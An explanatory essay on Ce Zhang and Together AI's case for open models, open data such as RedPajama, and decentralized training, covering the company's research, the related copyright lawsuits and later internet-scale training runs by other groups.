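# Ce Zhang's public case for open-source AI and decentralized compute

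## Who Ce Zhang is and what Zhang has said in public

Ce Zhang is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Together AI, a company that rents out computing power for training and running AI models. It specializes in open models, which their makers publish for others to download and change. Zhang has argued for such models, for publishing the data that goes into them, and for training them on computers around the world rather than in one large data centre. These arguments are part of a larger dispute over whether a few companies should hold the most capable AI, and whether it is safe to give such systems away. Zhang approaches that dispute as an engineer, and much of the politics people associate with Together AI comes from its chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash.

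### Career and company

Zhang studied at Peking University, earned a PhD at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and spent another year at Stanford, with the computer scientist Chris Ré as adviser in both places. The Org's *Ce Zhang*, a career listing, puts him on the faculty of ETH Zurich from July 2016 to July 2023 and at Chicago from June 2024. He holds the professorship and the company job at the same time: Hazy Research (2024), Ré's lab at Stanford, described Zhang as running a Chicago lab on distributed learning and efficient inference when not busy as CTO. (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training.)

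Much of Zhang's research in Zurich dealt with sending data between computers. Training a large model takes many processors, each working on its own share of the examples. Each processor computes a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for every number in the model, and the machines have to average their lists before the next step. For a model with billions of numbers, this means sending gigabytes at every step, and over a slow link the processors spend most of their time waiting. Zhang's remedy is communication compression, which shrinks what the machines send enough for a slow link to handle, for instance by rounding each correction to a few bits or sending only the largest ones. In Latent Space's *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*, a podcast interview from early 2024, Zhang said that a decade of work with Ré had always been about moving data, whether between machines or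 between levels of memory inside one chip.

Ré also introduced Zhang to Prakash, who had written an open-source spam filter, built a business around it and later worked on deep learning at Apple. Prakash had been talking with Ré about how to cut the cost of building models. Prakash told Latent Space that within five minutes of talking to Zhang, the decision to start a company was clear. The two founded Together in June 2022 with Ré and Percy Liang, another Stanford professor. Zhang's compression research gave them reason to think that a disparate collection of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, could build models while scattered across the internet, and their early plan was to see whether this would work.

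Together's current products are more conventional. AI Engineer, a conference organizer that profiles its speakers' companies, lists its three main lines of business as running open models for customers, fine-tuning them (further training on a customer's own data), and renting out clusters of GPUs. In July 2026 Together reported a valuation of $8.3 billion, over a million developers, and thousands of paying customers, including the coding-tool maker Cursor. The founders make a living from hosting the kind of model they argue for, so everyone who speaks for the company has a stake in those arguments, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

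The founders have also dropped the word "decentralized" from their descriptions of the business. An older biography, DistributedML's *Ce Zhang*, describes Together as "a decentralized cloud for artificial intelligence", and the University of Chicago still uses similar words. Zhang now writes of "a cloud tailored for artificial intelligence" on his website's *About Me* page, and the current slogan on Together AI's *About us* page is "Building the AI Native Cloud".

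### What the terms mean

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models but not the training data. Zhang told Latent Space that Meta's paper on the first Llama described the data recipe in fair detail, but that the data itself was missing. Someone with only the weights can use and retrain such a model but can't check what data it was trained on.

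In the strict sense, open-source AI requires weights, code and enough information about the training data, all under free terms. RedPajama-INCITE-7B, a language model that Together built with outside partners in 2023, comes close. The European Open Source AI Index's *RedPajama* records an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and a public copy of the data behind the base model. Companies, including Together, often say "open source" when they mean only open weights. For example, in Together AI's *The Frontier is Open* (2025), a colleague of Zhang's counts Llama 3 among the achievements of open source.

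Open data means that the training data, or a full recipe and code for rebuilding it, is public. It can be released without a model, as Together and its partners did with RedPajama-Data-1T in April 2023. One of the partners was DS3Lab, Zhang's group at ETH Zurich. The software developer Simon Willison explained at the time that the dataset was an attempt to recreate the 1.2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) on which Meta had trained the first Llama.

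People often confuse decentralized training with federated learning, two terms that concern where the computing happens. Decentralized training means training one model on computers in different places, over links much slower than those inside a data centre. Federated learning, as Google researchers first described it, trains a shared model on data that stays on people's phones, which send back only corrections to the model. One of the Latent Space hosts asked Zhang why he never used the word "federated". Zhang said it wasn't deliberate, but that so many people now use the term in so many ways that it has begun to lose any precise meaning.

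Zhang calls Together's own infrastructure "disaggregated". When the host objected that most clouds are, Zhang partly agreed, saying that Amazon's cloud also consists of many separate sites, but its customers know which region their work is running in. Together wants a layer that hides the location and the differences in hardware and reliability, so that the customer sees one service.

A disaggregated cloud therefore does not have to do any decentralized training, because a customer's whole training run can sit inside one of its buildings, connected by fast cables. Together could prosper as a cloud business even if nobody had shown that large models can be trained over slow links, so the company's growth is not evidence for or against that possibility.

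### Where Zhang has spoken, and where others have

Zhang's fullest statements on openness date from 2023 and 2024. On 8 June 2023, he discussed RedPajama with Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data-labelling company Snorkel AI, in the company's *Fireside chat*. The Latent Space interview, from early 2024, runs for about an hour. Prakash answers about as often as Zhang, so it is easy to confuse their views. Zhang takes the questions about data, research and architecture, while Prakash gives nearly all the answers about the company's purpose, its decentralized roots and the market for GPUs.

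The third source is a talk Zhang gave in 2024 at Data Council, a conference now called AI Council. In the slides, *Building an Eco-system for Open Foundation Models, Together*, Zhang set out what the open community lacked in data and computing power. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) In the abstract, *Building an Ecosystem for Open Foundation Models, Together*, Zhang described the job as jointly optimizing data, model architecture and infrastructure, and asked the audience for feedback. Neither the slides nor the abstract mentions regulation or corporate power.

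Zhang's later appearances have been less about openness. In September 2025 he sat on a panel about the future of search. The AI Conference's *Ce Zhang* lists "the role of open vs closed models" among the panel's subjects but doesn't report what any panellist said. According to Together AI's *NVIDIA GTC SAN JOSE*, Zhang and an engineer from Cursor spoke at the chip maker NVIDIA's conference in March 2026 about lessons from running models at scale. Liang and Hanna Hajishirzi of the University of Washington spoke at the session on open-source AI in research a day later.

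His written work is also technical, and nearly always co-written. His best-known paper on decentralized compute is *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, which he wrote in 2022 with Beidi Chen, Tri Dao and others. Dao later became Together's chief scientist. Plushcap's *Together AI Blog* credits Zhang and four others with a January 2026 company post about fast inference for Cursor.

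The company's advocacy has mostly come from people other than Zhang. Prakash signed the 2023 announcement of its first funding round, which is still its plainest statement about concentrated power. *The Frontier is Open*, from June 2025, reads like a manifesto, but its author mentions earlier jobs at the software companies Cloudera and Temporal, and Zhang worked at neither. Leon Song, a vice president of research, was the guest when the podcast Eye On A.I. covered open-source models that August (*#281 Leon Song*, 2025). Unsigned posts such as Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* make the practical case that keeping each layer of a system independent lets a customer swap in a new open model within minutes.

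By the summer of 2026 Prakash was making a similar case for openness to businesses. SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026) describes the argument as one about cost, control and keeping proprietary data away from other companies. The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution* (2026) reports that the pitch came as customers were balking at the price of the most advanced tools and open models from China had become nearly as powerful as the big American labs' systems.

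### The case, claim by claim

The argument closest to Zhang's own work is that openness lets other people learn from a project and correct it. He told Latent Space that Together rebuilt Llama's dataset in public to "learn from our mistakes in the reproduction together". Snorkel AI's *The Future of Data-Centric AI Day 2* (2023) summarizes another point he made at the Snorkel event, that open data lets people whose writing is in a dataset look for their own material, ask for its removal and later verify that it has gone.

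Publishing work lets others learn from it, but Zhang doesn't assume that they will. One complaint in the 2024 slides is that the open community had produced many similar models the year before, each with about seven billion parameters, and that "they don't build on each other".

Zhang told Latent Space that ideas should always be open, which is why the company publishes papers. He accepts keeping some of its software closed, explaining that those pieces are useful only to someone building a disaggregated cloud and that the team was too busy building one to release them. Prakash said more bluntly that the inference software "gives us a competitive advantage".

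Zhang's statements differ on how easily researchers can get computing power. In the interview he said he thought it had become easier for a researcher to get a GPU than a year earlier, and gave the example of Hessian AI, a German institute that shares its cluster with the community. A minute later, Prakash called the market for buying GPUs "very tight", with waits of at least two to three months. In the slides Zhang wrote that scarce and expensive computing was still holding the open community back, and that even a small, steady supply, such as eight GPUs, could do a remarkable amount for a research project. Later in the same slides, however, he wrote "we do not lack compute!"

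The two statements are consistent once you consider where the machines are. Training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, takes about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Zhang compared this with a pool of contributed computers that could perform 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in April 2020. At that rate, training would take about 129,000 seconds, or a day and a half. This assumes that every machine runs at full speed and never waits for another, which slow connections prevent. Zhang said a data-centre connection was a thousand times faster than an ordinary one. The calculation therefore illustrates what good compression might make possible, but it doesn't show that volunteers could have trained GPT-3 that quickly.

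This leads to the claim that cheaper, scattered computing would let more people build models, but only with an economic premise that comes from Prakash. He told Latent Space that foundation models learn from a subset of the web, so data gives the big laboratories no great lead, and the obstacle is capital. If compression makes cheap, scattered machines usable, building a model takes less capital. Zhang supplied the engineering argument, and he put it modestly in the slides, saying that better communication gives people more choices in building infrastructure and that some of those choices may be cheaper.

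Prakash says outright that a few companies should not control AI. In *Together's $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform*, Prakash (2023) recalled that the founders had seen models centralizing "within a small number of corporations" because GPU clusters cost so much, and that they believed open and decentralized alternatives would be important, "possibly critical for business and society". Prakash writes "we" and names Zhang among the founders who felt this way, so the post can fairly be read as reporting a shared belief, though the wording is Prakash's alone.

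Zhang's own nearest equivalent is milder. He writes in *About Me* that his research aims to "democratize machine learning for everyone to use it". But wide use doesn't require dispersed control. A company with a cheap, closed chatbot and a billion users has spread the use of AI widely while keeping all the control, and Zhang's sentence doesn't rule that out.

The two founders also differ on how far openness will go. In his 2023 post, Prakash set the goal of open models that "outrival closed models" and of open source as the default way to use AI. Zhang, asked on Latent Space about the quality of training data, said in passing that he expected "a diverse collection of models, both open and closed", and that Together wanted to be the engine behind them. He thought open models need data from beyond the public internet, but that some of those sources perhaps shouldn't be open, and that the community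 would have to find a balance. Zhang's prediction of a mix is a smaller claim than Prakash's and easier to defend, because it can hold even if closed models stay ahead for years, so long as open ones are good enough for people to study and build on.

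## Open models and open data: transparency and research access

Zhang's argument for open data starts from the first Llama release in early 2023, when Meta described its training data but didn't publish it. Together's public reconstruction of that data is worth doing only if a written description leaves out enough for the data itself to matter, a flawed copy is good enough to learn from, and other people build on that copy.

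### Rebuilding Llama's data

Weber, Fu, Anthony and colleagues (2024), with Zhang as last author, give the fullest account of the work in *RedPajama*. Version 1 of the dataset contains 1.2 trillion tokens from seven sources. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies 878 billion, and C4, which Google had already filtered from the same archive, supplies another 175 billion. These two sources make up 87% of the total. The rest is code from GitHub (59 billion), scientific papers (28 billion), books (26 billion), Wikipedia (24 billion) and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange (20 billion).

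Meta's recipe was less detailed than Zhang's account suggested, describing each data source in about a paragraph, and the team had to guess at the rest. Meta had used five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 without identifying them. The team picked one a year from 2019 to 2023, so three of its five are newer than any of Meta's. Meta had also removed low-quality pages with a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, but gave no details of the classifier. The team trained its own on 300,000 such pages and set the cutoff to keep about as many tokens as Meta had reported. Matching the size of Meta's web data doesn't mean the team kept the same kinds of pages.

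To test how close they had come, Weber and colleagues trained two models on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The 3-billion-parameter model beat open models of similar size by 3 to 5 points on HELM, a collection of language tests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Llama-7B. A version trained further on many language tasks outscored Llama-7B, but Llama-7B had no such training, so that result is weak evidence about the data.

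The team suspected two causes of the 4.1-point gap. Summit's older chips didn't support the number format that modern training relies on, which forced the team to make smaller corrections at each step. The data also probably differed from Meta's. The team couldn't tell how much each of these mattered. With Meta's data, they could have trained a second model on the same chips and compared the two. The unexplained gap is good evidence that a recipe isn't enough, because a team with Llama itself, Meta's paper and a supercomputer still couldn't work out why its own model was worse.

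### Version 2: filters the user can choose

Zhang's main lesson from version 1 was that the right way to filter data depends on what the model is for. Zhang wrote in the 2024 slides that a framework for exploring data quality might be more useful than another model with "a fixed, 'magical' dataset". Version 2, from October 2023, therefore leaves most of the filtering to the user. It holds 113 billion web documents in five European languages, taken from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. The team computed 46 quality measures for the roughly 33 billion better-written documents. Removing duplicates from that portion leaves about 30 trillion tokens, the figure Together usually quotes.

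Most of these quality signals are simple: the number of words, the share of lines that start with a bullet point, how often phrases repeat, how many words appear on a blocklist. Others are scores from small classifiers that estimate how much a page resembles Wikipedia, say, or a book. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023) includes code for combining them, using some of the rules that DeepMind applied to the data for its Gopher model. An imaginary recipe page would fare like this:

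| Signal | Rule for keeping a page | Recipe page |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 to 10,000 | 320 |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 4.6 |
| Symbols such as "#" per word | at most 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% | 65% |
| Characters in the commonest two-word phrase | at most 20% | 4% |

The page passes. A user who also wants version 1's filter requires the page to score at least 0.25 for resemblance to the pages Wikipedia cites. A list of ingredients might score 0.1 and be removed. Someone building a cooking assistant would leave that condition out, while someone using the same download to build a model for encyclopedic questions might keep it.

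The published example also has a small mistake. In the comment above the bullet-point rule, the programmer wrote that 90% of lines must start *without* a bullet, which would exclude the recipe page, but the code drops a page only if more than 90% of its lines start *with* one. Someone who followed the comment could build quite a different dataset from someone who ran the code. This is the kind of mistake Zhang had in mind, because anyone can find it.

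### What other people built

By October 2023, Together AI had counted more than 190,000 downloads of RedPajama version 1. The chip maker Cerebras cleaned it and removed duplicates to make SlimPajama, which takes up 0.9 terabytes instead of 3. The research institute AI2 put RedPajama's scientific papers and Stack Exchange pages into Dolma, the open dataset behind its OLMo models. Another dataset, Zyda, drew on SlimPajama. Zhang told Latent Space that Together had made RedPajama so that people could build datasets on it as well as models. His complaint that open models don't build on each other evidently applies less to the data.

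Companies also trained models partly on RedPajama, and Weber and colleagues list Apple's OpenELM, Snowflake's Arctic and Salesforce's XGen among them. RedPajama is no longer the only large open collection. Weber and colleagues put the raw pool of a rival project, DCLM, at 340 terabytes, compared with 270 for RedPajama's version 2.

### What open data can explain

Publishing the data shows what went into a model. It is less clear whether it also explains what the model does, but in one example from the paper it did. The team trained a small model on the web pages in RedPajama version 1 and tested how well it predicted text from Paloma, a collection built for such tests. It did better than models trained on several other well-known datasets, but the team pointed out that it had an advantage because Paloma contains text from RedPajama version 1. If the training data had been secret, the score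 would have looked like a plain success.

Usually, though, looking at the data isn't enough to tell how well a model trained on it will perform. Weber and colleagues trained nineteen small models, each on a different dataset or with a different filter. Unfiltered pages from one snapshot of version 2 gave an average benchmark score of 36.4. Removing near-duplicates and applying the full Gopher rules raised it to 37.6, close to the 37.9 of the best rival dataset. Yet the unfiltered pages produced the best predictions on Paloma. Zhang calls the link between data quality and model quality an open problem. With open data, anyone with the GPUs can run such experiments. Outsiders can also check the dataset for personal information and for overlap with common benchmarks, which the team didn't do thoroughly.

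Most open-weight releases don't allow any of this, because their makers publish little about the data. They still meet many users' needs. Prakash told Latent Space that the five most-used models on Together's service were probably all customers' fine-tuned versions of open models, and a customer can fine-tune a model without seeing its original data. Zhang also values open-weight releases, and wrote that Llama 1 brought the community "hope". But nobody outside Meta can do for Llama what the team did with Paloma. For learning how models come to behave as they do, OLMo, with its public data, is a better fit than a stronger model with open weights alone. Models with open data have often been weaker so far. The European Open Source AI Index, for example, puts RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter chat model in its "Limited" performance class.

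### The copyright problem

Books make up about 2% of version 1 but have caused most of its problems. Meta's recipe included Books3, a collection copied from a pirate site called Bibliotik, so a faithful reproduction had to include it too. Together's launch post described this part as "a corpus of open books", although the download page disclosed that it contained Books3. In October 2023, Books3 was removed from Hugging Face, the platform that hosted both datasets, over reported copyright infringement. Zhang and his co-authors write in the RedPajama paper that they removed it from their dataset too.

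The novelist Darius James has since sued Together. In the *First Amended Complaint, James v. Together Computer* (2026), filed in April, James and three other authors allege that the company downloaded pirated copies of their books, republished them and promoted the dataset, RedPajama, to attract customers to its cloud. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In cases filed by Darius H. James, Together Computer, Cerebras may raise* (2026), the company told the court that it had compiled RedPajama with researchers from Stanford, ETH Zurich and the Université de Montréal. Together could argue in its defence that academic research counts as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

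Much of the evidence in the related cases comes from companies' own disclosures about their data. MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023, had listed RedPajama's books in a published table of training data for one of its models. Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement* cites that table in describing the suit the firm filed for authors in March 2024. Two authors sued Apple in September 2025 after the company disclosed that it had used RedPajama, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025). James sued Cerebras over a research article in which the company described training on the Pile, an older open dataset, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Book author Darius James goes on offensive v. shadow libraries* (2026). Adobe's case involves data two steps removed from Together. The suit alleges that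 SlimPajama still contained pirated books after Cerebras had cleaned it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kleiner v Adobe Inc* (2026).

None of these cases has produced a ruling on whether using RedPajama was lawful. The Databricks suit is the furthest along. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed it once but let it proceed in April 2026 after the plaintiffs added evidence from documents exchanged before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). A hearing on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial is set for 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed suits against Apple, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Snowflake as still open in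 May.

Judges have so far ruled more favorably on training on books than on collecting pirated copies. In June 2025 one found that Meta's training of Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use, though PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the authors had offered no evidence of harm to their market. That same week, Judge William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic that training was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has approved the deal. The large combined case against OpenAI is still undecided. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs in it.

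Even a clear win for OpenAI might not protect Together, which is accused of distributing copies of the books as well as training on them. A company that trains on a dataset in private doesn't distribute it, so the law may end up treating open data more harshly than closed data. These cases also show companies that a published list of sources may become evidence against them. Secrecy is only a partial defence, though, since OpenAI was still sued and the Databricks suit survived on the basis of documents that the authors obtained through the court process.

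The Books3 episode also tests Zhang's claim that open data helps people get their own writing removed. Authors could find their books, and the books were removed from RedPajama. But people had already downloaded the dataset many thousands of times. Anyone who had the books could keep them or pass them on, and authors can check only the current version, not everyone's copies.

After a Latent Space host suggested books as a source of data, Zhang added transcripts, video and audio, and said that some data perhaps shouldn't be open. He said many organizations already hold enough private data to train very good models. Prakash suggested a marketplace that would give creators a fairer deal and a reason to take part.

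This would solve much of the copyright problem but weaken Zhang's original argument. A licence to train on a book need not include the right to republish it. The resulting model could have open weights, but other researchers would again have only a description of the data, as Zhang's team did with Llama. They would still learn far more from a complete list of titles and the processing code than Zhang's team did from Meta's paragraphs, and anyone who bought the same licences could repeat the work.

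### What Together keeps closed

Zhang's rule is that ideas should be open, but Together can decide which software to release. The company has released FlashAttention, for example, which speeds up models by moving less data inside a chip. It withholds parts of the software that runs models for customers, which Prakash described to Latent Space as a combination of 50 "tricks and techniques".

Besides citing the competitive advantage, Prakash argued that releasing Together's software would not be "overall that additive to open source", since good open alternatives exist. These reasons are in tension, because if the software is enough better than the alternatives to attract customers, open-source users would gain something from having it. Prakash also said that the company debates each decision, and that software it keeps closed today might be open six months later.

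Closed serving software makes claims about speed harder to check, though it doesn't stop anyone from studying an open model. The issue came up when Together criticized a comparison of inference services by Anyscale, a competitor. Zhang said he was glad someone had tried, but wanted a transparent protocol and checks on answer quality, because some ways of making a model faster also make it worse. He also worried that companies would tune their systems to the test instead of improving them. He wanted something like TPC, the benchmarks that database companies share. Prakash wanted an independent party to run the tests, since speeds vary with location and time of day. A public protocol would let customers compare services without seeing anyone's code, so Together can support this form of openness without giving up its advantage.

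## Decentralized training and competition

Although anyone can download RedPajama, few groups can afford to train a large model on it. Together's founders first hoped to change that by making scattered computers usable for training. Prakash blamed the price of GPU clusters for concentrating models in a few corporations. Together AI estimated in *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), a post about two of Zhang's papers, that one training run of GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million in rented computing.

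The company also saw a large unused supply of GPUs. Manufacturers had shipped 101 million for PCs in the last quarter of 2021 alone, and Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, had drawn on 40,000. Slow connections were the main obstacle to training on such machines, and Zhang's papers offered ways around them. The first paper, *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2022), says that cheaper training would open the field to small research groups and companies, and could "shift the balance of power positively". Zhang wrote it with eight co-authors, and he has not made as strong a statement about power on his own.

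The saving may be smaller than the company suggested. It compared the price of renting a GPU in the cloud with what the owner of a similar GPU pays for extra electricity and cooling, and the rental price can be 50 to 100 times higher. But the rental price also covers the chip, which anyone who buys a GPU for training has to pay for too.

### Dividing the work

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers divide the training in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage, and passes its outputs, or activations, to the GPU that holds the next stage. Gradients, which are used to adjust the model, later travel back through the stages. In data parallelism, several copies of the pipeline work on different examples, and the GPUs that hold the same stage average their gradients. For example, 64 GPUs could run eight copies of a model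 split into eight stages.

When connection speeds vary across a network, training speed depends heavily on which machine does which job. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one stage's gradients take up about 325 megabytes at two bytes per number. At the speeds Yuan and colleagues measured, sending them takes about 2 seconds between Virginia and Ohio, but 7 between Tokyo and London. There are far too many ways to assign the jobs to try them all.

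Their scheduler estimates how long an arrangement of machines will spend communicating, using the delay α and bandwidth β between each pair. Sending c bytes takes about α + c/β. GPUs that share a stage can't finish averaging until the slowest one does, so the data-parallel communication time depends on the slowest machine in the slowest group. For the pipeline, the scheduler matches machines in neighbouring stages so that the slowest pair is as fast as possible. It then looks for the fastest order in which to connect the groups, which is a version of the travelling salesman problem.

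The scheduler searches for a good arrangement by combining two existing ones, swapping machines between groups to improve the result, and keeping it if it beats the worst arrangement so far. A fast connection between two machines in the same group helps little, because the group still has to wait for its slowest connection. Swapping one of the two into another group lets the pipeline use their fast link.

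The team trained a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters on 64 V100 GPUs in five settings:

| Setting | Connection between machines or sites |
|---|---|
| One data centre, standard rental | 25 Gbps (gigabits per second) |
| One data centre, cheaper spare machines | 10 Gbps |
| Two data centres, in Ohio and Virginia | 1.12 Gbps |
| Four US regions | 1.0 to 1.3 Gbps |
| Eight regions on three continents | 0.3 to 1.3 Gbps |

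In the worldwide setting, the system ran up to 4.8 times as fast as the leading training software of the time. It was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower than that software running in a data centre, although Yuan and colleagues elsewhere give the upper figure as 3.5. The scheduler accounted for much of the gain, since assigning machines at random made training up to 2.7 times slower.

These results come from simulated slow networks. The team measured the connections between Amazon's data centres around the world, then slowed the links between its own GPUs to match. The GPUs were all of one type, none dropped out, and the team didn't train any model to completion. In a smaller test on a real network, 32 GPUs at two US sites trained models of up to 13 billion parameters at 26% to 30% of the chips' peak speed. But the connection between those sites ran at nearly 4 Gbps, more than three times as fast as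 the best long-distance link in the worldwide test.

### Sending less data

A good schedule puts heavy traffic on fast links but doesn't reduce it. *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2022), again with Zhang as last author, presents a way to shrink the activations sent between machines. Rounding them directly can ruin training, because later layers distort the rounding errors, which then no longer average out. Its method, AQ-SGD, rounds the changes in activations instead. The first time a training example comes up, one machine sends the activations in full and both machines keep a copy. The next time, it sends only the difference from that copy, rounded to 2 to 4 bits per number. As training settles down, the differences shrink, which also reduces the rounding errors.

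On simulated slow networks, AQ-SGD made fine-tuning up to 4.3 times faster for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or up to 4.9 times faster when the team also compressed the gradients. However, the method does little to reduce the activation data sent over the network unless training repeats the same examples. Fine-tuning normally repeats them, but developers who train a large model from scratch often use most of the text only once.

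*CocktailSGD* (2023) combines three ways of compressing gradients, the corrections each machine sends during training. Each machine picks some of its corrections at random, keeps the largest of those and rounds them to fewer bits. The savings multiply, so a machine that picks one correction in ten, keeps the largest fifth of those and halves the bits in each sends about a hundredth as much data, plus a little to identify which numbers it kept. In tests, compression of up to 117 times didn't harm the fine-tuning of models with up to 20 billion parameters. With connections of 500 megabits per second, training took about 1.2 times as long as in a data centre.

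*Accommodating LLM Training over Decentralized Computational Resources* (Yuan, 2023) gives an example of how much time such compression could save. Training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 32 machines, each with four A100 GPUs, takes about 200 hours of computation. Each machine also sends and receives 4 petabytes of data, which takes 93 hours at 100 Gbps. At 1 Gbps, the transfer would take more than a year, but compressing the data hundredfold would reduce that to 93 hours.

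| Connection | Compression | Communication | Total, if machines compute and communicate in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | none | 93 hours | 293 hours |
| 1 Gbps | none | 9,300 hours | 9,500 hours |
| 1 Gbps | 100-fold | 93 hours | 293 hours |
| 100 Gbps | 100-fold | about 1 hour | about 201 hours |

A company with a fast data centre can compress its traffic too, so training over a slow network would still take somewhat longer. The difference could nearly vanish if the machines send data while they compute, since 93 hours of communication fits inside 200 hours of computation. This assumes that hundredfold compression works when training from scratch, but CocktailSGD had shown it only for fine-tuning.

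### GPT-JT and OpenChatKit

Together put these ideas into practice in November 2022 with GPT-JT, which it built on a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, an open research group. Together trained that model further on 3.53 billion tokens over 1 Gbps links, according to its *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022). Ordinary data parallelism would have required 633 terabytes of traffic per machine and 1,440 hours of communication. Together's method skipped most of the exchanges and cut the traffic to 12.7 terabytes. The company put the remaining delay at less than 50% of the training time, and Yuan put it at 30%.

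The Decoder quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, calling GPT-JT an "attack on the political economy of AI". Clark imagined groups of people pooling their computers "over crappy internet links". But GPT-JT was a small project that ran on eight A100 GPUs, according to Yuan. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/2,500 as many as GPT-3.

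In March 2023, Together released OpenChatKit, a chatbot based on another EleutherAI model, this one with 20 billion parameters. According to Together AI's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023), the company fine-tuned the model using "a collection of compute nodes from across the Internet". Compression cut network traffic from 172 terabytes to 1.95 terabytes, and training ran 93.2% as fast as it would have over a data-centre network. The Decoder's *OpenChatKit* described this way of training as "probably the future of large-scale open-source projects".

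Together AI reported that it trained its next large model, RedPajama-INCITE-7B, from scratch on 3,072 GPUs inside one supercomputer, Summit, rather than on a decentralized network. GPT-JT and OpenChatKit are good evidence that slow network links are enough for fine-tuning, at least on professional hardware. Yuan described Together's pool as idle computing power at academic institutions, so neither project tested whether home computers would work.

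### Larger runs by other groups

Other groups have since trained whole models over the internet. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes such runs, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100 GPUs. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes combining their results.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *Covenant-72B*, training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Anyone could join, and a program tested contributions on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model, then used the scores to choose which ones to include.

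On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, although it did worse on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but Meta trained it on nearly twice as much text. By the same rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1.5 times as many as GPT-3. Zhang's calculation about training GPT-3 on volunteers' machines therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2024. But each participant in Covenant-72B's training was expected to provide at least eight B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre processors.

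Pluralis Research, another company in the field, came closer to Together's original idea. In *Agora* (2026), it reported that 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, had trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, with machines joining and leaving throughout. The system used pipeline parallelism, so no machine had to hold the whole model. For the same computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as H100s in a data centre. Pluralis had an interest in the result because it had argued in *Decentralized Training Looms* that decentralized training faced no core technical obstacle, but the run is still strong evidence for that view.

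Zhang and his co-authors were right that better algorithms could make slow connections usable. The harder problem is gathering enough computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough machines this decade.

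More participants also make training less efficient. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, machines train separately for long stretches before combining their work. According to Epoch AI, splitting a run among eight groups of machines this way reduces performance as much as losing a third of the computing would. Extending the trend suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

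Covenant-72B, which its developers described a few months after Epoch AI's estimate, did little to narrow the gap in computing. Its training run falls within the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations that Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier runs, and the model only roughly matches one from 2023. Compression makes cheaper connections usable, but somebody still has to pay for the processors, which fits Prakash's premise that capital is the main barrier.

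### Together's move into data centres

Together moved away from decentralized training as these groups took it up. Prakash told Latent Space in early 2024 that the company had 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs, mostly A100s and H100s, in data centres around the world. By June 2025, Together's disaggregated cloud covered more than a dozen data centres.

In Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), a co-founder wrote that investors had also committed to fund more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis drew 350 megawatts when Epoch AI described it in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Together's capacity will be larger than that, though it may be spread over many sites.

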